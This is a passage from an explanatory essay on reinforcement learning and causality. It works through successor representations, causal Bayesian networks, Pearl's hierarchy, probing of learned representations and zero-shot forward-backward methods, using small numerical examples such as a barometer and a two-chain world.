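# Do learned predictive representations encode causal structure, and how can we test a learning agent for a causal model?

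## Causal models, transition models and stored predictions

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent learns from rewards to choose good actions. The agent can be a program, a robot or a rat. Some agents learn how their surroundings change from one step to the next and use that knowledge to plan. Others keep a summary of what usually follows what, which researchers call a predictive representation. The best-studied one is the successor representation, a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each situation in the near future.

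Such summaries take little computation to use and often lead to good decisions. But they are learned from sequences of events, and one event can always follow another without being caused by it. A causal model describes which events cause which, well enough to predict the effect of a change that nobody has yet tried. Finding out whether a learner that stores predictions has also learned a causal model takes both mathematics and experiments. The answer also depends partly on definitions, because "model" and "encodes" mean different things in different fields.

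### What an agent can store

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. In state s, the agent picks an action a and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a). These probabilities make up the transition model. Each state also has an expected reward R(s). The process is called "Markov" because the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it picks each action in each state. Averaging the transition model over the policy's choices gives T^π(s′|s), the probability of moving from s to s′ when the agent follows this policy.

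The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s]

Because the future from s is one step followed by the future from s′, values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation: V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T^π(s′|s) V^π(s′), summed over the next states s′. (Some authors start the sum one step later, with the reward in the next state. The difference is bookkeeping.)

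A rat is at the entrance of a small maze. The left door leads to a corridor, which leads to a room with cheese worth 10, where the trial ends. The right door leads to an empty room. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the rat always goes left, the cheese room has value 10, the corridor 9 and the entrance 8.1.

A model-free learner stores only numbers like that 8.1, usually one for each action in each state. In Q-learning, the textbook method, the agent takes a step, adds the reward to the discounted best value it has stored for the new state, and moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards that sum. It never learns where the doors lead, and it chooses by looking up the action with the largest number. If someone removes the cheese, the value at the entrance stays at 8.1 until the rat has walked the route again, probably several times, because the correction moves back through the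 corridor one step at a time.

A model-based learner stores estimates of T and R and computes values from them when needed. It can simulate many journeys from its current state and average the results, or it can sweep repeatedly through all the states, applying the Bellman equation with the best action at each. Each sweep takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which soon becomes impractical as states are added. But when part of the world changes, the learner only has to update the corresponding part of its model. If the corridor is blocked, the rat corrects one entry in T, and the rest of its model still holds.

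An intermediate option is to store answers to particular questions about the future. The rat could store the number 0.81, its discounted number of visits to the cheese room when it starts at the entrance and goes left. Multiplying this by the worth of the cheese gives 8.1 again. If the cheese is replaced by something worth 4, the rat can calculate the new value, 3.24, without walking anywhere. But if a corridor on the route is blocked, 0.81 is wrong, and the number doesn't show which step of the route it depended on.

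The distinction used here between predictive models and predictive representations comes from a survey by Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), *Predictive representations*. They define a predictive model as a probability distribution over how a system's state changes. An agent can run this model forward to answer almost any question about the future if it has enough time to compute. A predictive representation stores precomputed answers to only certain questions. By this definition, a stored value is a very narrow predictive representation. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that other authors use the term differently.

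This classification does not include causes. A transition model has some causal content, since T(s′|s,a) is meant to give what happens when the agent takes action a in state s. But it covers only the actions available to the agent, and it treats the state as a single unit. We need a description that divides the state into parts to ask what would happen if an outside intervention changed one of them.

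### A causal network for a barometer

A causal Bayesian network consists of a graph and one probability rule per variable. The graph's arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing into it, and its rule gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

A stock example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* credits to Jeffrey (1969), has three variables. When the air pressure in a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. Pressure has an arrow to the barometer and an arrow to the storm, and no arrow joins the barometer and the storm. In other words, pressure is a confounder: a common cause that makes the reading predict the storm although neither affects the other. Suppose the numbers are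 these:

- Pressure is low on 25% of days.
- The barometer reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and on 10% of other days.
- A storm comes on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of other days.

The probability of any full description of a day is the product of the three rules, P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure). Someone who sees a low reading should therefore expect a storm with probability

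P(storm | reading = low) = (0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.1875 / 0.30 = 0.625.

With a high reading, the same calculation gives 0.125. So the barometer is a useful instrument.

Now suppose someone jams the needle at "low". This is an intervention, written do(reading = low). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains it, an intervention overrides whatever normally determines a variable and leaves every other mechanism alone, which amounts to breaking the arrows that point into that variable. The general recipe is the truncated factorisation formula, given here as in Richens and Everitt (2024), *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*:

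P(v | do(x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all variables not in x, if v agrees with x, and 0 otherwise.

Here v is a full assignment of values, x is the part set from outside, and paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. In the barometer network the formula deletes the rule for the reading and keeps the other two:

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275.

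That is the overall frequency of storms, because a jammed needle carries no information about the air. The probabilities 0.625 and 0.275 differ because the needle's reading predicts storms but does not cause them. For air pressure there is no such difference. Seeing low pressure and producing it both give a storm probability of 0.8, because pressure and storms have no common cause in this network.

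The arrows add causal information that the probabilities do not contain. The chains reading → pressure → storm and storm → pressure → reading both fit the same table of daily frequencies. If the needle drove the air pressure, jamming it would give a storm probability of 0.625. Further observation could not distinguish these graphs, but jamming the needle once might.

Knowing the order of events helps identify the causal graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by the computer scientist Judea Pearl showing that, under a handful of conditions, time order and probabilities together determine the graph. One condition, which is easy to violate, is that the variables include every common cause. If air pressure is left out, for example, the remaining data show only a storm following a fall in the barometer reading. A learner that assumed it had every relevant variable would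 draw an arrow from the barometer to the storm. Learners that store which events follow which are vulnerable to this mistake.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* labels seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions about observation, such as what a symptom tells me about a disease. Doing covers questions about intervention, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. Imagining covers questions about counterfactuals, or what would have happened in the same case had something been different, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

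A made-up medical case shows how much the answers can differ between levels. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) imagine a drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors tend to prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant patients have that symptom. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone were given the drug and 40% if no one were. The drug looks good in the records because the people who receive it were likely to live anyway. Of the patients who went untreated and died, only about 2% would have lived if they had received it. No trial can measure that last figure directly, because it depends on what would have happened to the same people under a treatment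 they never had.

Bareinboim and colleagues use a structural causal model to compute all three kinds of answer. It is more detailed than a causal Bayesian network because each variable is an exact function of its parents and some background noise, with a probability distribution over the noise. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost every such model, no lower level settles all the questions at a higher one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for any structural model there is another with identical observations and different effects of interventions. Causal inference from records is still possible, but it requires extra information, such as knowledge of the graph.

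The theorem also implies that a causal Bayesian network is enough to answer questions about interventions but, in general, not questions about counterfactuals. Suppose the pressure was low yesterday and a storm came, and we want to know whether it would have come had the pressure been high. The network gives a storm probability of 0.8 under low pressure and 0.1 under high pressure. If every day that would have a storm under high pressure would also have one under low pressure, the probability that yesterday's storm would still have come is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. If no day would have a storm under both, the probability is zero. Both possibilities fit the network, so a learner could have a complete causal Bayesian network and still have no basis for choosing between them.

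Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of doing, which is reasonable because an agent that acts sees the results of its own interventions. But this describes only the data the agent receives, and what the agent keeps from that data is a separate question.

### Three senses of "encodes"

An agent can have causal information in three senses. The information is recoverable if an analyst could compute it from what the agent stores or how the agent behaves, available if the agent's own decision process can read it, and used if the agent's behaviour depends on it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest published scheme. It found that across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, "representation" can mean a state that carries information, a state in a usable form, or a state that plays a causal part in behaviour.

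Recoverability is the weakest claim, and it can sometimes be proved mathematically. For instance, Richens and Everitt show that, under certain conditions, the policy of a sufficiently adaptable agent is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. An outside procedure can query the policy in many altered environments and reconstruct the model from the policy's outputs. The proof leaves open whether anything inside the agent performs that reconstruction.

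The difference between recoverable and available is one of computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. By the classical measure of information the messages reveal the enemy's plans completely, since unlimited computation would decrypt them. To anyone who cannot decrypt them they reveal next to nothing. The measure Xu and colleagues propose makes the reader explicit. Let V be the set of prediction methods a reader is able to apply, and let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average prediction error (in log probability) that any method in V achieves when guessing Y from X. The usable information is then

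I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X).

When V contains every possible method, this is the classical measure. With a smaller V, processing can create usable information, which is impossible under the classical measure. For example, decrypting a message makes much more information usable to an ordinary reader, though it would add nothing for a reader who could use any method. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that takes much further processing to read.

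When we test an agent for a causal model, the right V is whatever the agent's own decision process can compute. Researchers seldom know what that is, so they usually substitute a probe, a simple decoder trained to read a variable from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the variable is present in an easily readable form, so the rest of the network could probably read it too.

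A successful probe does not show that the rest of the network uses the information the probe finds. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises probing in general for relying on what activity correlates with upstream and not on what it does downstream. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe the extreme case: a network's internal activity splits into two parts, one part contains a faithful model of the world, and the output depends only on the other. Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by changing the internal state and observing the output. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of product reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network generated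 negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it generated positive text.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, accepts such edits as evidence that a representation influences behaviour. However, it warns that an edit may disturb several features at once, or work through a pathway the network does not normally use.

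In the barometer example, whether an agent has a causal model can depend on what we mean by the question. A ship's computer might keep a full record of how often each combination of pressure, reading and storm has occurred, and decide whether to sail by looking up the frequency of storms for the current reading. An analyst who knows the direction of the causal arrows can compute from this record that a jammed needle leaves the chance of a storm at 0.275. The effect of the intervention is therefore recoverable, given the analyst's causal knowledge, but it is not available to the computer, which only looks up frequencies by reading. If we added a routine that deletes the rule for the reading and averages over pressure, the effect would become available without any change to the record.

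To test whether the computer uses the routine, someone has to jam the needle, tell the computer that it is jammed, and see whether the computer still stays in port as if the risk were 0.625. If it stays, the record may still contain everything an analyst needs. If it sails, it may have calculated the effect of the intervention, or it may only have stored a response to jammed needles. Distinguishing between these requires an intervention that the computer has not encountered before.

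## How the successor representation computes value

Dayan (1993) introduced the successor representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. To generalise, a learner that has estimated the value of one state should carry the estimate over to similar states, so it needs a good measure of similarity. Distance on a map is a poor measure, since two nearby spots on either side of a wall can be a long walk apart. Dayan proposed that states are similar when similar states follow them, and showed that a learner can learn which states are similar with the same error-correcting method it uses to learn values.

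The successor representation is a table M with one row and one column per state. The entry M(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows its policy. A visit now counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, two steps later as γ², and so on. Two states with nearly identical rows will have nearly identical values wherever the rewards are.

### Expected visits and values

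Write the probabilities T^π(s′|s) as a matrix, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. The square of this matrix gives the probabilities for two steps ahead, its cube those for three steps, and so on. Adding them all up with discounting gives the table:

M = I + γT^π + γ²(T^π)² + γ³(T^π)³ + …

The identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, stands for the visit that the agent is making now. The sum is finite because γ is below 1. Multiplying M by γT^π shifts every term one place along, which leaves everything except the first term. So γT^πM = M − I, which rearranges to (I − γT^π)M = I, and therefore

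M = (I − γT^π)^(-1).

Now put the rewards of all the states in a column r. The Bellman equation becomes V = r + γT^πV, or (I − γT^π)V = r, and so

V = Mr.

The value of a state s is V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)r(s′), summed over all states s′. Each state s′ contributes its reward multiplied by the agent's expected visits to it.

A learner chooses whether to start in state 1 or state 2 of two chains, 1 → 3 → 5 and 2 → 4 → 6, and has no further choices. State 5 has a reward of 10, state 6 has a reward of 1, and the trial ends at either. A learner that starts in state 1 reaches state 3 one step later and state 5 two steps later, so with γ = 0.9, row 1 of M is (1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.81, 0). Row 2 is likewise (0, 1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.81). Multiplying by the rewards gives V(1) = 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and V(2) = 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, so the learner starts in state 1.

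Some authors, including Carvalho and colleagues, start counting at the next state. Their table is T^π(I − γT^π)^(-1), which has 0.9 where M has 0.81. It equals (M − I)/γ, so either table can be computed from the other. Sherstan, Machado and Pilarski (2018) point out in *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* that Dayan counted from the present, whereas researchers in reinforcement learning usually count from the next step.

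### Learning the table without a transition model

The formula for M starts from T^π, but a learner can build the table without ever estimating T^π. The future from s consists of the present visit and the discounted future from the next state, so each row of M obeys its own version of the Bellman equation:

M(s,·) = e_s + γ Σ T^π(s′|s)M(s′,·)

Here e_s is a row with a 1 in position s and zeros elsewhere. A learner that has just moved from s to s′ has one sample of the right-hand side, namely e_s + γM(s′,·). The temporal-difference rule moves the stored row a fraction α of the way towards that sample:

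M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α[e_s + γM(s′,·) − M(s,·)]

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) gives the rule in this form. At each step it corrects a whole row of the successor matrix, whereas ordinary value learning corrects a single number. The learner keeps no count of how often s has led to s′ and can discard each transition after the update.

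In the two-chain world nothing is random, so α can be 1. If the table starts as the identity matrix, the first walk down the left chain sets M(1,3) to 0.9 on the move from 1 to 3, then M(3,5) to 0.9 on the move from 3 to 5. M(1,5) is still 0, because row 1 was updated before row 3. On the second walk, the learner updates row 1 using the new row 3, discounted by 0.9, and M(1,5) becomes 0.81. Predictions about a distant state therefore spread back one step per walk, as the effect of a changed reward does in Q-learning.

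The learner estimates the reward in each state separately, which is easy because it only has to average the rewards it receives there. To evaluate a state, it multiplies each entry in that state's row of M by the corresponding reward and adds up the results, without simulating future steps. The drawback is that M takes more memory. Russek and colleagues note that a task with S states needs a table of S² entries, whereas a model-free learner could store only S state values.

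The same table can also predict signals other than reward. Sherstan and colleagues gave a learner in a small grid world 50 signals to predict, introducing a new one every 50 episodes. One set of predictors learned each signal's long-run total directly, while the other learned only its immediate size in each state and multiplied by M. The second set did better on every signal at most learning rates, and on 45 to 49 of the 50 at the other four. It did worse at the beginning, while M was still inaccurate.

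### Changed rewards and changed routes

Suppose the rewards in the two-chain world are swapped, so that state 5 has 1 and state 6 has 10. The learner can find this out even if it is placed directly in states 5 and 6. It then multiplies the old table by the new rewards, gets the correct values V(1) = 0.81 and V(2) = 8.1, and switches to state 2 without walking either chain again.

Now suppose the rewards return to their original values and the routes are swapped instead, so that state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. Suppose also that the learner sees this only on trials that start in state 3 or state 4. It corrects rows 3 and 4, and its values for those states become 0.9 and 9, which are correct. But the temporal-difference rule changes a row only when the learner leaves the corresponding state, so rows 1 and 2 stay as they were. The learner still computes V(1) = 8.1 and V(2)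 = 0.81, although the correct values are now reversed, so it wrongly chooses to start in state 1. It has experienced all the facts it needs to choose correctly (state 1 leads to state 3, state 3 now leads to state 6, and state 6 is worth 1), but it has no way to combine them.

Russek and colleagues simulated both kinds of change in larger mazes, modelled on the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. In one, the agent explored at random and then received a reward several times at one location, without walking there. On its first trial from the start it took the shortest path. In the other, the agent had learned a route, and the simulation then blocked it and repeatedly placed the agent next to the barrier. On its next trial from the start it headed for the barrier. The simulations failed this second test under every parameter setting, so slow learning cannot be the explanation.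 (Rats can take the detour at least sometimes, according to early experiments that Russek and colleagues cite.)

The same paper proposes two repairs. SR-MB stores T^π and recomputes M from it by matrix inversion before each decision. When it meets the barrier, it corrects one row of T^π, and the next recomputation updates every affected row of M. SR-Dyna records individual moves and replays them between decisions, applying the temporal-difference rule to each one as if it had just happened. In the two-chain world, replaying the old moves 1 → 3 and 2 → 4 once each would be enough to correct rows 1 and 2. SR-Dyna also passed the detour test if it had enough replay; with too little, it failed that test but still adapted to changed rewards. Both repairs use one-step information stored alongside M.

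### Recovering the transition model from the table

Carvalho and colleagues write that the successor representation discards information about individual transitions. That is a fair description of how the learner behaves when a route changes, but it isn't true of an exact, complete table. Take row s, subtract the present visit, and what remains is γ times a weighted average of the rows of the next states. The weights are the transition probabilities. Since M has an inverse, only one set of weights fits, and solving for all of them at once gives

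T^π = (I − M^(-1))/γ.

In the two-chain world, row 1 of M^(-1) is (1, 0, −0.9, 0, 0, 0), so row 1 of the recovered matrix is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). This is correct, because state 1 always leads to state 3.

This gives only T^π, which averages over the agent's choices. Imagine a room where the left door leads to A and the right door to B, and another room where each door leads to A or B with equal probability. An agent that picks doors at random has the same T^π, and so the same M, in both rooms. To tell them apart, it needs a table with a row for each action, M(s,a,·), which counts the expected visits if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. From such a table the full transition model follows:

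T(·|s,a) = (M(s,a,·) − e_s)M^(-1)/γ

Lehnert and Littman (2019) give both inversions in a footnote to *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, so the transition model can be recovered from exact tables. The agent seldom has access to it, for reasons that are derived from the definitions and are not reported experimental findings.

The agent's decision rule multiplies M by the rewards and picks the best result, without inverting M. An agent with an extra routine that inverted M, corrected the changed transition and rebuilt M would be doing what SR-MB does, and would count as a model-based learner. It would also have to invert M before the update, because inverting a half-corrected M can give invalid probabilities. After the learner has seen the crossed routes from states 3 and 4 only, for example, the inversion gives the step out of state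 1 a "probability" of 1 for state 3, 0.9 for state 5 and −0.9 for state 6. An analyst could tell from the negative number that the rows of M are inconsistent, but the agent would still multiply M by the rewards.

A learned table also contains errors, and inversion can magnify them enormously. Take a world with two states, A and B, where the agent moves to either with equal probability at every step, and let γ be 0.99. The exact table is

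- row A: 50.5 visits to A, 49.5 to B
- row B: 49.5 visits to A, 50.5 to B.

Suppose the learner has row B exactly right but has 50 for both entries in row A, an error of about 1%. If A has a reward of 10, the learner computes values of 500 for A and 495 for B, where the correct values are 505 and 495. This error hardly matters for choosing actions. But inverting the table gives a probability of 1.01 for moving from A to B and 1 for moving from B to A, which describes strict alternation between the states instead of coin flips.

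In general, an error E in the table produces an error of roughly (I − γT^π)E(I − γT^π)/γ in the recovered transition matrix. When γ is near 1, this is at most about four times E, but E itself can be large because the entries in each row of M add up to 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, each row adds up to 100, so errors of 1% across a row can total 1, the largest value a transition probability can take. With γ = 0.5, errors of the same percentage would change each probability in this example by at most two percentage points.

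Finally, few practical systems store the full table. With a camera image as the state, there would be more rows than any memory could hold. They use successor features instead, which count expected amounts of chosen features in place of visits to states. If φ(s) is a list of d numbers that describes state s, the successor features are

ψ^π(s) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | s₀ = s],

which is row s of M multiplied by the feature lists of all the states. When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s)·w, the value is V^π(s) = ψ^π(s)·w. The weights w describe the task. If there is one feature per state, this is the ordinary successor representation again.

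The two-chain world needs only two features, one for being in state 5 and one for being in state 6. Then ψ(1) = (0.81, 0), which lets the learner compute the value of state 1 for any rewards at the two ends. But many worlds would produce the same two numbers. The route could run through state 3 or state 4, or it could be a single step that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends the trial. With fewer features than states, even exact values of ψ(1) can't distinguish these worlds.

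But compression doesn't always destroy the transition model. Lehnert and Littman consider a three-by-three grid in which only entering the right-hand column brings a reward. A representation that records only the agent's column reduces the grid to three states, yet still correctly predicts the rewards of any sequence of moves. They show that a version of successor features can learn such representations, which an agent can use to plan. In this grid, the agent can recover a transition model of the columns but not of the rows.

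A network can also do the reverse, storing transition probabilities and outputting expected visits. Fang, Aronov and colleagues describe such a network in *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation*. It is a recurrent network whose connection strengths approach T^π as it learns. When the current state switches on one neuron, activity circulates through the connections. Each pass adds the prediction for one step further ahead, and the activity settles at the corresponding row of M. The paper compares this network with one that learns M itself by the temporal-difference rule and stores it in its connections. Both give the same output for the same world. But if the recurrent network's connection from state 3 were rewired to lead to state 6, its output for state 1 would also change, without the agent having to walk from state 1 again.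 A researcher who finds rows of M in the activity of a network or a brain therefore still has to find out what the connections store.

### Dependence on the training policy

Even with fixed routes, M is correct only for the policy the learner followed when it learned M, and a change in rewards can make that policy a bad one. Suppose state 4 has a second exit, which leads to a new state 7. State 7 has no reward during training, so the learner always goes from state 4 to state 6, and M(2,7) is zero. If a reward of 100 is then placed in state 7 and the learner finds out about it, multiplying M by the new rewards still gives V(2) = 0.81, because M predicts no visits to state 7. The learner therefore starts in state 1, for a value of 8.1, although starting in state 2 and taking the new exit would give it 81.

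Russek and colleagues built a maze test on this principle. SR-MB failed it even though it stores a transition matrix, because that matrix, T^π, is averaged over the agent's old choices. SR-Dyna passed after 10,000 replayed moves. Each replayed move updated the table as if the agent would take the best action under the new rewards, so the replay revised the policy and the table together.

A learner can also keep the predictions of several policies. Generalised policy improvement is a rule for combining them. For each stored policy π_i, the learner has successor features ψ^(π_i)(s,a) for every action. Given the weights w of a new task, it chooses

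a = argmax over actions a of max over policies i of ψ^(π_i)(s,a)·w.

The agent works out what each action would be worth if it followed each old policy afterwards, and takes the action with the highest value. If it had once practised going from state 4 to state 7, it would have a second table with M(2,7) = 0.81 and would find the value of 81 at once. Carvalho and colleagues give the example of an agent in a kitchen that knows how to open a drawer containing a fork and a knife, and how to open a fridge containing milk and an apple. When its task is to fetch milk, the weights select the milk feature, so the fridge policy has the highest value and the agent opens the fridge.

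The resulting behaviour is at least as good as the best stored policy. It can be better, because the learner repeats the comparison at every step and can switch policies, but it isn't necessarily optimal. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the shortfall by a sum of three terms. They depend on how far the new task's weights are from those of the nearest practised task, how badly a weighted sum of features fits the new reward, and how inaccurate the learned successor features are. Universal successor features remove the first term by making the task weights an input to the network, which then has to generalise to policies it never practised.

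None of this helps with the crossed routes, because every table in the library dates from before the change. Taking the maximum over their predictions still gives an outdated prediction.

### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

Current work pursues the same idea on a larger scale. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first explores without a specific task, then must immediately act well for a new reward function. Di Ventura and colleagues define the field to exclude both further training and explicit planning at test time. They exclude planning because it uses an extra structure, such as a world model, to produce behaviour that the learned representation doesn't already contain. By this definition, whatever a zero-shot agent has learned about the world must already be in a form its decision rule can use directly.

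For continuous worlds, researchers replace the table by the successor measure. It assigns to every region of the state space the discounted time that the agent can expect to spend there. The most widely used way to learn it is the forward-backward representation. As *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the method, it trains two networks, F and B, each of which outputs a list of d numbers. F takes a state, an action and a code z that selects one policy π_z from a large family, and B takes a future state. Training adjusts them until

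F(s,a,z)·B(s′) ≈ M^(π_z)(s,a,s′)/ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the frequency of state s′ in the reference data. The training signal comes from the same recursive equation that the rows of M obey.

Given a new reward, the agent averages r(s)B(s) over states from the data to get a code z_r, a compressed version of the reward column r. In each state, it then takes the action with the largest F(s,a,z_r)·z_r. This rule follows from V = Mr. The value of an action is the sum of M(s,a,s′)r(s′) over future states, and replacing M with F·B·ρ turns this sum into F(s,a,z_r)·z_r. The network holds predictions for a whole family of policies, and z_r also directly selects the one that suits the reward.

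The method already works on physical robots. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a forward-backward model in simulation and used it to control a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. Without retraining, the robot could imitate a recorded motion, move into a given pose or act on a newly specified reward. Because a simulation never matches a real robot exactly, the researchers varied the masses, friction and joint offsets during training, and gave the policy its recent history of observations and actions as input. The robot's tolerance for different dynamics thus comes from training on many variations. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses forward-backward representations to transfer zero-shot control from simulation to real robots.

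Zero-shot methods are more limited than their name might suggest. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which is infinitely many in a continuous world. With fewer dimensions, the predicted optimal values are always arbitrarily wrong for some reward functions. The compression that makes successor features impossible to invert therefore also limits which tasks the agent can do well.

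Zheng and colleagues found a second problem in training. The predictions depend on the policies and the policies depend on the predictions, so a change in one keeps changing the other. In a toy world with three states and three actions, the method had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Their alternative is closer to Dayan's original table. It learns predictions only for the policy that generated the data, then improves on that policy once. It converged in the toy world within 40,000 steps and raised average performance by 24% across ten benchmark domains. The gains were uneven. The score of a simulated four-legged robot rose from 246 to 645, but that of a two-legged walker fell from 400 to 379. A single improvement will also not reach the best policy when that policy is several improvements away from the one that generated the data.

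*Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several other ways to represent the successor measure that don't assume linear rewards. It's unclear whether any of them is better overall. Di Ventura and colleagues compared leading methods in a grid world of 104 states, small enough to compute every error exactly, and found that the total errors were comparable but came from different sources.

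These systems also have difficulty when routes change. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) trained forward-backward models in grid worlds whose walls and doors moved between episodes. A model trained on a single layout settled on a sensible action in each state. A model trained on a mixture of layouts averaged their futures, and its policy was suboptimal in every layout, including those it had trained on. The two-chain world shows how averaging can cause this. If half of a learner's data come from the original routes and half from the crossed ones, with nothing to tell them apart, it will expect 0.405 visits to state 5 and 0.405 to state 6 from either start. It will therefore value both starts at 4.455 and have no reason to prefer one, although in each world one start is ten times better than the other.

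Bobrin and colleagues address this by letting the agent infer which world it is in. A second network takes a short sequence of moves, without rewards, and summarises the current dynamics as a list of numbers, which is then fed to F as an extra input. In some experiments this doubled the returns. It also helped in layouts the agent had never seen, when they trained it on 30 four-room grid worlds and tested it on 20 others. After one walk from state 3 to state 6, such an agent might well switch to the correct prediction for state 1, which Dayan's learner cannot do. But it would first need training on worlds with crossed routes, or on worlds similar enough for the network to generalise from them.

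## What predictive representations leave out of a causal network

A successor representation (M) and a causal Bayesian network can both be drawn as arrows between nodes, with numbers attached. But a node in the network is a single variable, such as air pressure, while a node in M is a complete state of the world.

### Whole states and separate variables

In a panel of ten lamps that flicker independently, whether a lamp is lit at the next moment depends only on whether that lamp is lit now, so a causal network needs two numbers per lamp, or 20 in all. The panel has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and M has a row and a column for each, which makes 1,048,576 entries. Replacing the third lamp with a less reliable one changes two of the network's 20 numbers but practically every entry in M.

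The same thing happened on a small scale with the crossed routes, where new exits from states 3 and 4 also made rows 1 and 2 wrong. If T′ is the new transition matrix and M′ the new table, then

M′ − M = γM′(T′ − T^π)M.

When only the transitions out of one state s change, the correction to each row i in this formula is proportional to M′(i,s), the expected number of visits to s starting from i. So every state from which the agent can reach s needs a new row.

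A transition model over whole states has part of this problem too, since the new lamp alters all 1,024 rows of T^π. The causal network avoids it by dividing the state into variables, each with its own mechanism. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) calls this property modularity. An agent with separate mechanisms can predict the effects of a combination of interventions it has never tried, by combining mechanisms it learned on different occasions. According to the paper, this should help most when data are scarce for the size of the system, or when the agent considers actions unlike those in its training data. The paper also argues that, with enough data on the relevant actions, a generic transition model can be sufficient without any causal machinery.

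Successor features come closer to a network if each feature is a variable. With one feature per lamp, the new lamp would spoil only the predictions for the third feature. But this works because the lamps are independent. If the third lamp drove the fourth, the predictions for both would be wrong, and the stored totals would contain no trace of the connection between them. (Successor features can also pick up links that don't exist.)

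A causal network is also not always compact. Luczkow (2020), in *Structural Causal Models for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that standard methods for learning causal graphs fit many reinforcement learning environments badly. One test case in the thesis is a gas of hard spheres. Any sphere may eventually hit any other, so a single graph that holds at all times must connect every sphere to every other, even though very few collide at any one step. Luczkow instead learns a separate, sparse graph for each time step.

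The two formalisms also treat the policy differently. If a network includes the agent's action as a variable, the policy is the rule for that variable, so changing the policy changes only that rule. In M, every entry depends on the policy.

### A lamp and a buzzer

The arrows themselves also mean different things: causation in the network, but in M only what tends to follow what. A learner watches a lamp and a buzzer. On one trial in ten, the lamp lights, the buzzer sounds one step later, and the trial ends. On the other nine trials nothing happens. There are two possible explanations:

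- In the trigger world, the lamp lights at random, and a sensor that picks up its light sets off the buzzer.
- In the timer world, a hidden timer goes off on one trial in ten. It lights the lamp at once and sounds the buzzer a step later. The lamp has no effect on the buzzer.

With γ = 0.9, the learner ends up with M(lamp, buzzer) = γ = 0.9 in both worlds. From the start of a trial, it expects 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 discounted buzzes, also in both. Every other entry of M is the same too, so inverting M gives the same T^π. Compression does not cause this ambiguity, because a learner that kept a perfect record of every trial could not tell the worlds apart either.

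Now someone switches the lamp on by hand. In the trigger world the buzzer always follows, but in the timer world it follows on only one trial in ten, when the timer was about to go off anyway. So P(buzzer | do(lamp)) is 1 in the first world and 0.1 in the second, even though P(buzzer | lamp) is 1 in both. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) proves a general version of this, in which X and Y both copy a hidden variable. Observing X then reveals the value of Y, but Y has the same distribution whether X is forced to 1 or to 0.

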